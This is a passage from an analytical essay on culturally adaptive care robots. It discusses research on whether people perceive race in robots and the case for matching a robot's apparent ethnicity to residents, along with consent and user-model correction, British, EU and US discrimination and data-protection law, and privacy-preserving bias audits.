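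The way a provider offers a care robot greatly affects how many people accept it. In the Tokyo care provider's survey, 13 per cent of people wanted care from a robot and another 71 per cent would accept it on recommendation. Staff at a care home might recommend a robot to English residents but only mention it to Gujarati ones, perhaps because they had read that Gujaratis don't like robots. If both groups felt as the survey's respondents did, 84 per cent of the English residents would accept the robot, compared with 13 per cent of the Gujarati residents. The home's records would then show a large ethnic difference that its staff had created.

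Such a difference could also sustain itself. A group that receives few robots has few chances to become familiar with them, and in Pew's survey unfamiliar people were half as likely to be interested as those who had heard a lot. A later survey would probably find G still reluctant. Evidence is missing here, as it is when a robot never offers Mrs Mehta brass bands, but for thousands of people rather than one.

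High acceptance can also lead to unfair treatment. If a survey finds that one group is especially open to robots, a care provider short of staff may give that group robots and keep its human carers for others. In Pew's survey, 42 per cent of respondents thought it likely that only people who could not afford a human caregiver would use robot caregivers, and 64 per cent thought robot caregivers would make older people feel more isolated. Someone may agree to a robot because the only alternative is being alone, and this does not show that they prefer a robot to a person.

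Berridge and colleagues cite a report that ageing departments in 21 US states had given older people more than 20,000 furry robot pets. To judge whether the distribution was fair, a department would need to record not just who received a robot, but also whom it offered one, how it described the offer, what else it offered, and why people refused.

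## The robot's apparent race and matching it to the user

People may also refuse a robot because of how it looks or sounds. The CARESSES trial varied its robot's greetings and topics by culture, but English, Indian and Japanese residents all got a Pepper with the same white plastic body. A designer could also give Mrs Mehta a robot with brown "skin" and a Gujarati accent, hoping she would trust it more. This could work only if people see race or ethnicity in robots, and researchers disagree about whether they do.

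### What it means for a robot to have a race

Sparrow (2019), in *Do robots have race?*, argues that a robot can have a race even though it has no ancestors, because race is a social relation and not a fact about anyone's body. On his account, a robot has a race if people identify it as Black or White, for example, and treat it differently as a result, much as they do with each other. If someone calls a robot Black on a questionnaire but treats it no differently, only the first condition is met.

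Sparrow also counted the colours of 125 humanoid robots in a research database and found that 90 were entirely or mostly white and three were mainly black or brown. He suspects that engineers choose white because it looks futuristic, but he thinks people may still see these robots as White.

Colour is only one of the cues that lead people to put a robot in a social category. *Gender and Age Stereotypes in Robotics for Eldercare* (2022) sorts these cues into appearance, voice, behaviour and details about the individual, which would include a name. As with people, the cues point to different kinds of background and can conflict, as they would in a brown-faced robot with a broad Leicester accent.

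A robot's name and place of origin alone can change people's opinion of it. In a podcast episode by Bartneck (2019), *Robots and Racism*, the psychologist Friederike Eyssel describes showing Germans the same picture of a new robot. Some read that it had a German name and came from Germany, and others that it had a Turkish name and came from a university in Istanbul. The first group rated it as more capable, more sociable and better designed. This looks like favouritism towards their own group, but some may have trusted German engineering more.

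### The dispute over whether people see race in robots

The best-known evidence comes from a video game in which players see a man holding a gun or a harmless object and must decide in a split second whether to shoot. Psychologists designed it after police in New York killed Amadou Diallo, an unarmed Black man who was reaching for his wallet. Americans tend to be quicker to shoot armed Black men than armed White men, and quicker to decide not to shoot unarmed White men than unarmed Black men. This pattern is called shooter bias. *Robots and racism* (Bartneck, Yogeeswaran and colleagues, 2018) added pictures of a small humanoid robot in different skin tones and found the same bias against the dark version.

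Ogunyale, Bryant and Howard (2018), in *Does Removing Stereotype Priming Remove Bias?*, objected that the players had answered questions about Black and White Americans before the game, which could have brought stereotypes to mind. In their own study, 198 people watched a black or a white toy-sized robot act out emotions. They recognised anger 64 per cent of the time in the black robot and 59 per cent in the white one, and happiness about half the time in either. The differences were too small to suggest bias. But the researchers had no comparison group that answered questions about race first, so they couldn't show that such questions cause bias. Black plastic may also remind people less of skin than a realistic brown does.

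Addison, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2019), in *Robots Can Be More Than Black And White*, tested the objection more directly. They removed the human pictures from the game and asked about race only afterwards. The 106 players still showed a tiny bias. They took 5 to 8 milliseconds longer to spare an unarmed dark robot than an unarmed light one, about 1 per cent of their reaction time. They shot armed robots of both colours equally fast.

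In a second experiment, with 312 players, Addison and colleagues added a brown robot and concluded that the bias had disappeared. Their results don't fully support this. The test for bias narrowly missed significance (p = .073), and each person played only 60 rounds instead of 128. According to a footnote, people who played with one of the three robot models still took 9 milliseconds longer to spare the black version than the white one. A care home would be rash to buy robots in several colours in the hope of reducing prejudice.

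When asked, most players also gave the robots a race (86 per cent in the first experiment and 75 per cent in the second), even though "does not apply" was the first answer listed. But offering a list of races encourages people to pick one, and players often disagreed about which to pick. Only 47 per cent called the dark robot Black in the first experiment, and 28 per cent in the second.

Other researchers have found little or no evidence that a robot's apparent race affects how people respond to it. Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?* (2026) contrasts the studies that found bias with *A Kind Apart* (Banks and Koban, 2022), which reported that a humanoid robot's skin tone and sex had "scant influence" on how people stereotyped it. Participants seemed to stereotype it as a robot instead. The anthropologist Lionel Obadia, who observes people with real robots in Europe and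 Asia, told the magazine that race had not emerged as a significant factor. He doubts that the results of American experiments with pictures apply elsewhere.

Both sides could be right about what they measured, because a delay of a few milliseconds in a shooting game might have no visible effect on a conversation. Obadia's objection matters for care homes because residents meet an actual robot, often for weeks. But so few robots are dark that he can't have had many chances to see how people treat them, and an observer may not notice that a resident dislikes a robot if the resident only says she is tired.

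Averages can also hide differences between people. In another of Eyssel's experiments, White Americans on average attributed the same mental abilities to a lighter and a darker robot. But those with strong prejudice against African Americans judged the darker robot differently from those with little. If this is typical, a robot's colour could matter a great deal to only a few residents.

### Choosing a robot for a job

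In *From Human Bias to Robot Choice*, He, Zhang and Barfield (2026) ran two experiments in which 1,038 Americans chose between robots. The sample had roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black, Latino and White participants. In the first experiment, 421 people saw pictures of four empty workplaces and picked one of six robots for each workplace. The robots differed only in colour. Four had human skin tones, one was silver and one was teal. The table shows the percentage of participants who chose each robot.

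| Workplace | Light | Medium | Brown | Dark | Silver | Teal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 27.9 | 15.0 | 7.6 | 4.3 | 21.5 | 23.6 |
| Home tutoring | 23.5 | 9.3 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 24.5 | 30.6 |
| Construction site | 8.8 | 7.8 | 11.9 | 19.0 | 23.0 | 29.5 |
| Sports field | 8.1 | 8.1 | 15.2 | 20.0 | 24.5 | 24.2 |

People chose the light robot about three times as often for the hospital as for the construction site, while the dark robot's share was more than three quarters lower in the hospital. The silver and teal robots together received 45 to 55 per cent of choices in every workplace, though the light robot was the most popular single option in the hospital. How human-like the robots looked made no significant difference.

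White participants did not drive the preference for light robots in the hospital. Only 17 per cent of them chose the light robot, compared with 21 per cent of Black, 36 per cent of Latino and 38 per cent of Asian participants. About nine White participants (8.6 per cent) and about three Black participants (2.9 per cent) chose the dark robot. He and colleagues write that, across all four workplaces, Black participants had a 133 per cent stronger preference for dark robots than Asian participants did, but their results table shows odds only 57 per cent higher, and the difference is not statistically significant.

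In the second experiment, 617 other people saw the same workplaces with a human professional in each picture. Half of the pictures fitted a stereotype, such as a White hospital worker or a Black athlete. After a stereotypical picture, 19.2 per cent chose the robot whose skin tone matched the person they had just seen, compared with 6.9 per cent after the other pictures. He and colleagues report a nearly sixfold increase, but that figure is an odds ratio from a statistical model, whereas the percentages differ by a factor of 2.8.

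Most of that difference may come from participants' existing preferences for certain robots in each workplace rather than from the people in the pictures. In the hospital, for example, the stereotypical professional matched the light robot, which was already popular there, while the other professional matched the brown robot, which was not. In the first experiment, where the pictures showed no people, the robots that would have matched the stereotypical professionals averaged a 17.3 per cent share across the four workplaces, and those that would have matched the others averaged 7.8 per cent. By this rough comparison, seeing a stereotypical professional raised the matching robot's share by only about two percentage points, although the average could hide a larger effect in one workplace.

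The first experiment is therefore the stronger evidence, but its participants, whose average age was 36, were choosing robots for a workplace shown on a screen, and none of them received care from the robots. The six robots also differed only in colour, so participants had nothing else to base their choice on. A resident usually meets one robot and can judge it by what it does.

### The reasons people gave

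The participants also explained their choices in writing, and *Why That Robot?* (He, Zhang and Barfield, 2026) analysed 4,146 of these explanations. A language model sorted them into categories and matched the researchers' consensus on 83 of 100 test answers. Fifty-two per cent of the explanations were practical, and 22 per cent were about feelings, such as a robot seeming friendly or calming. Only 1.2 per cent mentioned identity or a social stereotype.

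People often said that a light robot looked cleaner in a hospital and that a darker one would show less dirt on a construction site. He and colleagues suspect that such reasons can hide an unconscious bias, though they acknowledge that written answers can't prove it. The practical reasons may also be sincere, since hospitals have long used white for coats and walls, and dark overalls do hide dirt. Adding a pure white robot and a pure black one to the six would help to tell these explanations apart. If people wanted a clean-looking robot, most of those who chose the light-skinned one should choose the pure white one instead.

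The popularity of silver and teal suggests that care homes could simply avoid robots with human skin tones. *Stereotypical nationality representations in HRI* (2023) notes that Sparrow has proposed blue or green robots for this reason. Participants' explanations were more likely to say that a robot should look neutral or should not have a human skin colour when the robot was very human-like (10.6 per cent for the most human-like design, against 2.5 per cent for the least). But colour alone may not make a robot neutral. Sparrow thinks people may still see a silver robot as White, and an accent or a name can suggest an ethnicity whatever the colour of the body.

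### The argument for matching

A designer who wants to match the robot to the user could argue as follows:

1. People trust others who resemble them.
2. This carries over to robots.
3. More trust means better care.
4. A robot should therefore resemble its user.

The first claim describes a real tendency, which psychologists call affinity bias, but people can resemble each other in many ways, and race is just the easiest one to show in a robot's appearance. Mrs Mehta may feel closer to a White woman of 82 who plays the cornet than to a Gujarati accountant of 30.

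Evidence is mixed on whether people trust a robot more when it resembles them. In *Choosing the best robot for the job* (2020), 61 people ranked the CVs of 24 avatars that differed in skin tone, gender and competence, then worked with two of them. Participants ranked the avatars mainly by competence, but also showed some affinity bias, a preference for those similar to themselves. They tended to trust the teammate they had ranked higher. Because competence had decided most of the ranking, the study provides little evidence of how much resemblance affected trust.

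He and colleagues' hospital results count against the second claim. Their second experiment paired light robots with White people, medium with Asian, brown with Latino and dark with Black. By that scheme, only about 10.5 per cent of participants in the first experiment chose a matching robot for the hospital, compared with 16.7 per cent if they had chosen at random among the six. Many people avoided skin tones altogether, but even among those who picked one, about 19 per cent chose their own, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Giving every patient a matching robot would have gone against most of these participants' choices.

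Resemblance may matter more when a machine disappoints someone. In *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026), 215 people had a job interview with a realistic AI avatar and were then rejected. According to TUM's *Perceptions of avatars depend on gender and skin color*, trust was high before the rejection whether or not the avatar resembled the applicant. Afterwards, people were more likely to suspect bias if the avatar's skin colour differed from theirs, but those who matched it in only gender or only skin colour felt the most unfairly treated. If this applied to care, a robot that refused a resident a second dessert might seem less biased if it looked like her, but matching only her gender or only her skin colour could make the refusal feel more unfair than matching neither.

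Matching a robot's voice or manner to the user's background is also risky. The older Black Americans in Green and colleagues' study mostly wanted a voice assistant to reflect Black culture but disagreed about how. In Basoah and colleagues' experiment, speakers of African American English preferred an assistant that did not imitate their dialect.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotypically Yours*, found a similar division among users of AI companions, chatbots that act as friends or partners. They interviewed 12 users, none over 50, who each chose a race and gender for a new companion. Most gave it their own race, and one said this made it easier to befriend. The users then talked to two versions of the companion without being told which was which. One was instructed to act out its assigned race and mention it naturally, and the other to have no race. Nearly everyone preferred the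 version without a race, and some even thought it played the assigned race better. These users apparently liked the idea of a companion like themselves, but not one that kept saying things like "Growing up as an Asian woman".

The choice of race can also change a companion's character in ways the user did not ask for. The same researchers had three language models answer personality questionnaires as people of different races, genders, ages and incomes. All three models portrayed Asian people as more submissive than White people. On a scale from 16 to 80, the gap between Asian and White women was about 4 to 10 points. Two of the three also portrayed Black men as more aggressive than White men. These tendencies may not carry over from questionnaires to conversation, but if they did affect a care robot, an "Asian" companion might give in too easily when Mrs Mehta didn't want to take her tablets.

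The third claim, that more trust means better care, holds only to the extent that the robot's advice is good. Suppose Mrs Mehta follows 60 per cent of the robot's advice, and a matching face and voice raise this to 80 per cent. If 90 per cent of the advice is good, then out of every 100 pieces of advice she will follow 18 more good ones and 2 more bad ones. If the robot often mishears her and only 60 per cent of its advice is good, she will follow 12 more good ones and 8 more bad ones. Groups that a robot understands poorly would therefore gain least from trusting it more. One of the 12 companion users raised a related worry, that a maker might use a matching race to win more trust than the product's quality justified.

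None of these studies measured whether matching a robot's apparent race to the user's improved anyone's care. Sparrow gives a plausible example of where it might. In a clinic with mostly African American patients, he expects that a robot they saw as White would get different results from one they saw as Black. Nobody seems to have tested this prediction.

Even if the first three claims were true, the conclusion would also depend on the drawbacks of matching. Somebody would have to decide which race Mrs Mehta is and which face represents it. A robot in a shared lounge cannot match everyone, though it could change its voice. *Robotics has a race problem* (Sparrow, 2019) describes a further dilemma for designers. If they build only white robots, they invite accusations of racism, but if they make robots look Black, Brown or Asian, they assign those races to machines whose job is to serve. A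 safer way to get any benefit from resemblance is to let residents pick the robot's voice and colour. Then the robot doesn't need to classify them, and those who don't want it to resemble them can choose a colour such as teal.

### When a resident rejects a group

Letting residents choose also creates a problem. Suppose Mr Clarke's robot speaks English with a Nigerian accent, and he asks for one that doesn't sound African.

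If Mr Clarke said this about a Nigerian carer, granting the request would wrong her. The manager would be moving her because of her ethnicity, she would probably know why, and she might lose shifts or the chance to work with residents she likes. Changing a robot's voice doesn't harm the robot, so the main reason for refusing doesn't apply. Mr Clarke also has to live with the voice in his own bedroom, which is a reason to agree.

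Changing the accent can still hurt other people. Nigerian staff who hear that the manager removed it after a complaint may reasonably conclude that she regards voices like theirs as a fault. In the lounge, the change would also affect residents who like the voice or share the accent, so the case for granting the request is much stronger in his room than in a shared space.

His reason matters too, more so with a carer than with a robot. He may be hard of hearing and unable to follow an unfamiliar accent. The carer can speak more slowly, face him or write things down, and the manager should try all of this before moving anyone. Changing a robot's voice is simpler. The voice may instead frighten him because someone with a similar accent once attacked him. Staff should then change the robot's voice at once, and the manager might also arrange a different carer for a while, if the first one agrees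 and loses no pay. If he simply despises Africans, the manager should refuse to move the carer.

Asking Mr Clarke for his reason may not reveal it. He et al. warn designers to question practical-sounding requests, since people rarely mention race even when their choices follow racial stereotypes. If Mr Clarke says he can't understand the accent, staff can play him similar sentences in two accents and count how many he repeats correctly. The test would be worth doing before changing a carer's work, but it would be a lot of trouble for a robot's voice in a private room, where the result hardly affects the decision.

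The manager can avoid most of this by offering every resident the same list of voices. Mr Clarke then picks one he likes, and nobody has to approve a request to exclude a group. But prejudice can still have the same effect unnoticed. If nearly every resident switches away from the Nigerian voice, it will almost disappear from the bedrooms, though nobody decided to remove it. Keeping a variety of voices in the shared rooms would partly counter this.

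A robot can also make it easier for staff to grant Mr Clarke's request about the carer. If he refuses her help with his exercises, they may send the robot instead. She may be glad to avoid his insults, but if she loses the shift as a result, the manager has let him exclude her because of her ethnicity, whatever accent the robot has.

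## Consent, correction and discrimination law

A care home can let residents pick their robot's voice from a list without anyone having to classify them. But if a robot adapts its greetings, songs and advice to a resident's background, somebody has to supply information about that background. The resident may want to correct that information, and the home has to make sure the robot does not treat her worse because of it.

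### Who decides what a resident's culture is

The designers first choose which backgrounds the robot can record. If their list of options contains "Indian" but not "Gujarati" or "British Asian", neither Mrs Mehta nor a nurse can enter a closer match. The home can then ask Mrs Mehta or her relatives, rely on its staff, or let the software infer her background.

When a group is small, software that infers membership often assigns people to it wrongly. Suppose the software detects a Gujarati accent in 90 per cent of the people who have one, and wrongly detects it in 5 per cent of everybody else. In a home with 5 Gujarati speakers and 95 other residents, it will on average label 4.5 of the Gujarati speakers correctly and 4.75 of the others wrongly, so more than half of its Gujarati labels will be wrong.

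Inferring Mrs Mehta's background saves her the time it would take to answer questions, but if the software guesses wrong, she has to notice the mistake and find somebody who can fix it. She may not even know that it has guessed. Andriella and colleagues point out that people who consent to a robot's camera and microphone may not know what the software will infer from the recordings.

Questions can also be insulting if the robot asks them selectively. If it asks only brown-skinned residents where they are from, they may reasonably feel that the home regards them as foreigners. The home can avoid this by asking every resident the same questions, and by asking about preferences instead of identity. Knowing which language a resident wants the robot to speak, what it should call them, and what they like to eat and listen to is also more useful than knowing an ethnic or cultural label.

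### When a resident can no longer answer

Suppose Mrs Mehta develops dementia and can no longer explain what she wants. Her nephew tells the staff that she is a devout Hindu and would like devotional songs, although she gave up her religion decades ago.

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires staff to assume that she can decide for herself until they establish otherwise, and to give her all practicable help to do so. If she can't make a particular decision, they must act in her best interests. They have to consider her past and present wishes and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her, and consult her family where practicable. The nephew can help them work out what she would have wanted, but his own wishes for her don't settle the matter.

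A user model should record who supplied each entry and when, so that staff can weigh conflicting accounts. If Mrs Mehta said on admission that she was not religious, and her nephew said last week that she was Hindu, her account deserves more weight. A single "religion" field would keep only his, because it is the latest.

The right choice is less clear if Mrs Mehta now hums along to the songs. Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1990s that the values someone held while competent should govern her care even after she has forgotten them. Rebecca Dresser objected that carers should give priority to what the person experiences and enjoys now. For songs, Dresser's view seems right, because staff can watch Mrs Mehta's face and stop the music if she dislikes it, and enjoying a tune does not commit her to anything. If the robot told her it was time to pray, however, it would be treating her as a believer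 after she had chosen not to be one.

Relatives can also provide information that a resident no longer can. Some people with dementia increasingly rely on their first language, so a nephew who asks the home to let the robot speak Gujarati may help his aunt a great deal, even if he is wrong about her religion.

### Whether culture can be stored in a profile

All of this assumes that a resident has a culture that somebody can record. In 2014, Selma Šabanović, Casey Bennett and Hee Rin Lee challenged that assumption, arguing that people make and change culture locally, in their dealings with each other. They said designers should aim for "culturally robust" robots that can work with these local changes, instead of robots with a fixed model of each nation's culture.

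Ornelas, Smith and Mansouri similarly argue in *Redefining culture in cultural robotics* that roboticists mostly equate culture with national culture, which ignores subcultures, hides differences within a culture and leaves out refugees and stateless people. They conclude that if culture emerges from interaction, nobody can explicitly program cultural behaviour into a robot. For example, the residents of one lounge might start greeting their robot with a mock salute. That would be part of the lounge's culture, but no expert could have listed it in advance under "English" or "Gujarati".

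This is a strong objection to profiles that stay fixed after experts write them. It is less helpful for deciding what the robot should say on its first day, before any local customs exist. Residents and staff should therefore be able to change the robot's behavior themselves, and perhaps teach it local customs such as the salute.

In *Diversity-aware social robots meet people*, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa (2022), members of the CARESSES group, instead keep the stored knowledge and extend it from culture to gender, age, disability and sexual orientation. They argue that no learning system can find out everything about a person from data alone, so a robot still needs to start with knowledge about the groups that person belongs to. They would reuse the CARESSES software.

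One of their examples is Mayra, a fictional 34-year-old Sri Lankan woman who is isolated in Genoa. Her robot helps her with Italian and suggests a local organisation where women meet and share their cooking experiences, and she makes a friend there. The suggestion may be kind, but the robot could also have reached it by stereotyping a foreign housewife. As with the earlier CARESSES scripts, the same people wrote both the robot's guess and the user's happy reaction to it.

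Adding more groups also makes the profiles harder to fill in. Five characteristics with four options each give 1,024 combinations, far more than any survey of older people could cover. The designer can instead add up a separate adjustment for each characteristic, but the sleep apnoea model did this with age and sex and got worse for older women and younger men. Each characteristic is also another sensitive fact to store about the resident. Recchiuto and Sgorbissa describe a framework but report no trial of it.

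### What 22 people asked about wellbeing robots

For *Who Owns the Robot?*, Axelsson and colleagues asked 22 people about robots that coach users in wellbeing exercises. Six visitors to a science festival each did a short exercise with a robot. Twelve attendees of a conference for women in computer science and four academics interested in the history and philosophy of science watched a video instead. All 22 filled in a worksheet on six issues, including data security, transparency and equality between users, and then discussed it. The researchers took notes without recording anyone, and grouped the written answers into themes.

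One academic worried that robots would treat everybody as "white western users" and ignore other people. A computer scientist feared that a robot would give inappropriate advice to users from different cultures, and suggested training it on data from many cultures. Another conference participant said that a robot's dialogue had to be relevant to everyone, or "it can only talk about yoga and green juice". These participants were worried about robots that ignore a user's background, so removing every cultural entry would not satisfy them. More diverse training data might, although it would not show which culture a particular user wants the robot to assume.

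The academics also said they would not use such a robot if their employer could see the data, and imagined having to "perform a type of wellness" for it. They thought a health care provider might be different. A care home is partly like both, because it provides care but also has power over its residents. A resident who knows that staff read the robot's records may feel obliged to sound cheerful.

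The study can't show how common these worries are, because Axelsson and colleagues recruited all their participants at events at the University of Cambridge, and only one of those who gave their age was over 35. But the participants came from countries including China, India, Brazil and Romania, and the study is one of the few in which people outside robotics raised the cultural question themselves.

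### Letting users see and correct the user model

Andriella and colleagues recommend that users, and the carers of vulnerable users, should be able to review and override what a robot does at any time. In their proposal, the robot signals when it is recording, sending data or using stored data. It shows what it has inferred as well as what it has collected, and explains its behaviour on request. Users can pause or reset it, change its behaviour and delete their data. They can also choose how much it may sense and personalise in each setting, instead of accepting or refusing everything.

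Mrs Mehta's screen might then read "Probably likes devotional songs, because your file says Hindu", with a button to remove the entry. She would see the reason as well as the guess, so she could correct the cause of several mistakes at once.

A reset would bring the mistakes back if it deleted everything the robot has learned about her but left "Hindu" in her file. The robot would return to its cultural profile and, with the strong profile described earlier, would have to offer the songs another eleven times before dropping them. A reset should therefore remove the label too, or at least keep her refusals.

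Privacy settings would not prevent every disclosure. Andriella and colleagues note that bystanders can infer private facts from how a robot behaves towards someone. If the robot greets Mrs Mehta with a namaste in the lounge, everyone there learns something about what her file contains.

Andriella and colleagues report no test of these recommendations. They list as open questions how to make the controls intuitive for people without technical knowledge and how to present inferences so that users can contest them. In the CARESSES trial, residents could correct the robot by talking to it, but only in the second week, and the trial did not test this feature separately. There has also been little study of how people experience being remembered by a robot. Earlier work concentrated on building robots' memories, so *Not Forgotten* (2026), a video experiment with 43 people, examined how a robot's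 memory affects what people think of it.

A simple study could test whether older people can use these controls. A researcher could show residents an invented person's user model containing three known errors and count how many each resident finds and corrects. Comparing residents with different accents would show whether correction by voice works equally well for them.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

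A care home has legal duties whether or not a resident complains to the robot. In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 covers services as well as jobs, so it applies to a care home's use of a robot. It protects religion as well as race, which it defines to include colour, nationality and ethnic or national origins. The Act's main provisions took effect on 1 October 2010.

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying the same practice to everyone when it puts one group at a particular disadvantage and cannot be justified as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The table applies these definitions to three things a robot might do.

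| Behaviour | Likely kind of discrimination | What a court would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| It greets Mrs Mehta with a namaste because of the label in her file | Direct, if any | Whether the greeting is worse treatment or only different treatment |
| It asks her less often whether she is lonely, because its profile assumes that Indian families look after their own | Direct | Whether her ethnicity was the reason |
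| It mishears her more often, although it has no data on her ethnicity | Indirect | Whether the home can justify making residents rely on speech |

The home cannot defend the profile by showing that it is right about most Indian families. In 2004 the House of Lords ruled that British immigration officers at Prague Airport had directly discriminated against Roma travellers by questioning them more sceptically than others because Roma were more likely to claim asylum. Baroness Hale explained that the law requires people to treat each other as individuals, even when an assumption about a group is often true. The home's good intentions would not be a defence to direct race discrimination either.

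Separating people by race counts as less favourable treatment in itself. A care home may hold an afternoon of devotional songs for anyone who wants to come, but it may not send Gujarati residents to it because they are Gujarati. The Act does allow proportionate steps to meet a group's particular needs, which could probably cover an optional speech recogniser for Gujarati-accented English.

The home could more easily defend a claim about misheard speech, because indirect discrimination can be justified. Its defence would be weak if a more accurate speech recogniser or a simple call button was available at reasonable cost. Mrs Mehta would have difficulty proving the disadvantage, because she can't tell how well the robot understands anyone else.

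### The rules in the European Union

The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 uses the same two concepts and covers health care and other services. Member states had to bring it into national law by July 2003. It does not cover different treatment based on nationality. The EU's directive on religious discrimination applies only to work, so whether a care home may treat a Hindu resident differently because of her religion depends mostly on national law.

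Discrimination against a group can also harm people outside it. In a mainly Roma district, a Bulgarian electricity company installed its meters about six metres up, so high that customers could hardly read them. A shopkeeper there who was not Roma complained, and in 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that the directive could protect her. The Englishwoman who married into a Punjabi family could probably make a similar argument if she received worse service because of her surname.

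The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, prohibits the use of data revealing ethnic origin, religion or health unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and the provision of health or social care. The care exception covers only what is necessary, so it would more easily justify recording a resident's need for an interpreter than a guess about her favourite films. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that the prohibition also covers data that reveal such facts indirectly. A list of the devotional songs a resident has asked for may therefore count as religious data, even if nobody has recorded her religion. Residents have the right to see their data, to have errors corrected and, in many cases, to have the data erased. Britain kept very similar rules after it left the EU.

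The AI Act adds rules for software that classifies people. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed some of these rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The table shows the dates that now apply, which are also in European Parliament Research's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on using biometric data to infer a person's race or religion | 2 February 2025 |
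| Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Permission to use ethnic data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions | 27 July 2026 |
| Duty to tell people when a system reads their emotions or categorises them from biometric data | 2 August 2026 |
| Full requirements for high-risk uses, including emotion recognition and the kinds of sensitive biometric categorisation that remain legal | 2 December 2027 |
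| Full requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The EU AI Act bans using biometric data, which come from physical or behavioural characteristics such as a face, to infer a person's race. A robot in a German home therefore must not guess a user's race from her face, and probably not from her voice. The ban does not mention first language, so software that only infers her likely language may be legal. The ban also does not cover guesses from her name, since a name is not biometric, though the GDPR still applies to them.

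The ban on estimating people's emotions at work protects carers but not residents, whose emotions the robot may estimate as long as the home tells them. A robot that estimates the emotions of everyone on camera would therefore break the law when a carer came into view, unless it did so for a medical or safety reason.

The high-risk rules will mostly not apply to a robot that only chats and suggests songs. Under the 2026 amendment, software used solely for assistance or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A failure in reminders to take heart tablets could do so, although whether the high-risk rules apply also depends on what kind of product the robot is. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act excludes systems that exist only for scientific research. A university could therefore build a robot for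 a study without meeting these requirements, but data protection law would still apply.

### The rules in the United States

Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which include most nursing homes. It offers little protection to someone who buys a companion robot for use at home.

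The US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under this law in 2024. It requires health care providers to make reasonable efforts to identify clinical decision tools that use race or national origin as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Providers had to comply by 1 May 2025. A robot that reports residents' pain to nurses might be such a tool, but one that recommends music would not. The duty to identify tools also does not cover the most common problem, because a speech recogniser can work badly for an ethnic group without using ethnicity as an input. The rule separately requires providers to take reasonable steps to give people with limited English meaningful access to care.

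Indirect discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate impact, is much harder to challenge in the United States than in Britain. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals cannot sue over it under the regulations for Title VI, the main ban on race discrimination in federally funded programmes. In April 2025, an executive order directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority. A resident in New Jersey whose robot often mishears her because of her Gujarati accent would therefore probably have a weaker claim than Mrs Mehta has in Leicester.

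### Checking for bias without creating a new risk

An auditor has to know which residents are Gujarati to find out whether a robot mishears them more often than others. Once a care home has that list, someone can steal it, staff can use it to decide who gets a robot and who gets a carer, and a programmer can give it to the robot's language model. Collecting the data for a harmless purpose does not prevent later misuse. Dutch officials recorded citizens' religion for routine administration before the Second World War, and the German occupiers used the registers to find Jews.

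The 2026 amendment to the AI Act tries to resolve this with a new Article 4a. It lets the makers and users of AI systems, including low-risk ones, process data on ethnicity to detect and correct bias that is likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination. They may do this only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must replace names with codes where possible, restrict access to the data, not share it with other parties, delete it once they have corrected the bias, and record why they needed it. Europe's data protection authorities had asked for narrow limits of this kind in January 2026, according to National Law Review.

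Article 4a allows makers and users of low-risk systems to look for bias but does not require them to. A home that never checks its companion robot for bias still complies with the article, even if the robot's behaviour breaches equality law.

The ban on sharing the data also makes it harder to find a gap. Suppose a home has 3 Gujarati speakers and 30 other residents, and the robot's error rate is 8 percentage points higher for the Gujarati speakers on average. If individuals' error rates vary within each group with a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error of the home's estimate is

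8 × √(1/3 + 1/30) = 4.8 points

The 95 per cent margin of error is then about 9.5 points either way, so the home could not rule out that there is no gap. Read literally, Article 4a stops the home from sending its list to the maker, which could combine data from many homes.

Homes could avoid this problem by sharing only their results, so that no list leaves the building. If twenty similar homes each calculated their own gap and sent the maker only that number, the average would have a margin of error of about 2 points. This would not work for a home with a single Gujarati resident, because the gap would reveal information about her individually.

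If a home deletes the data because it has fixed a problem, it also has to ask everyone for it again before the next check. It should check after major updates, because Kolluri and colleagues found that shrinking a speech recogniser could widen the performance gap between groups.

Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 allows an organisation to use data on ethnicity, religion or health to monitor whether it treats groups equally. This provision does not cover decisions about a particular person, and anyone can object in writing. An auditor can therefore have a list of this data that the robot cannot access, much as Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend for medical software. A care home that wants its robot to greet a resident in Gujarati needs a separate legal basis, such as the resident's consent.

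A maker can also pay volunteers from each group to test the robot instead of using residents' data. Article 4a would require this if the test was good enough. Volunteers can reveal problems with accents, but healthy volunteers will not speak like a resident with dementia in a noisy lounge.

Residents may refuse to give their ethnicity, and those whom the robot serves worst may be the most reluctant. Suppose the robot understands 90 per cent of what five Gujarati residents say and 60 per cent of what five others say, an average of 75 per cent. If four of the second five decline to take part, the audit will report an average of 85 per cent. If the robot understands 90 per cent of what non-Gujarati residents say, the measured gap will be 5 points instead of 15. More residents might agree to take part if the home could promise that neither the robot nor the staff who look after them would ever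 see their answer.
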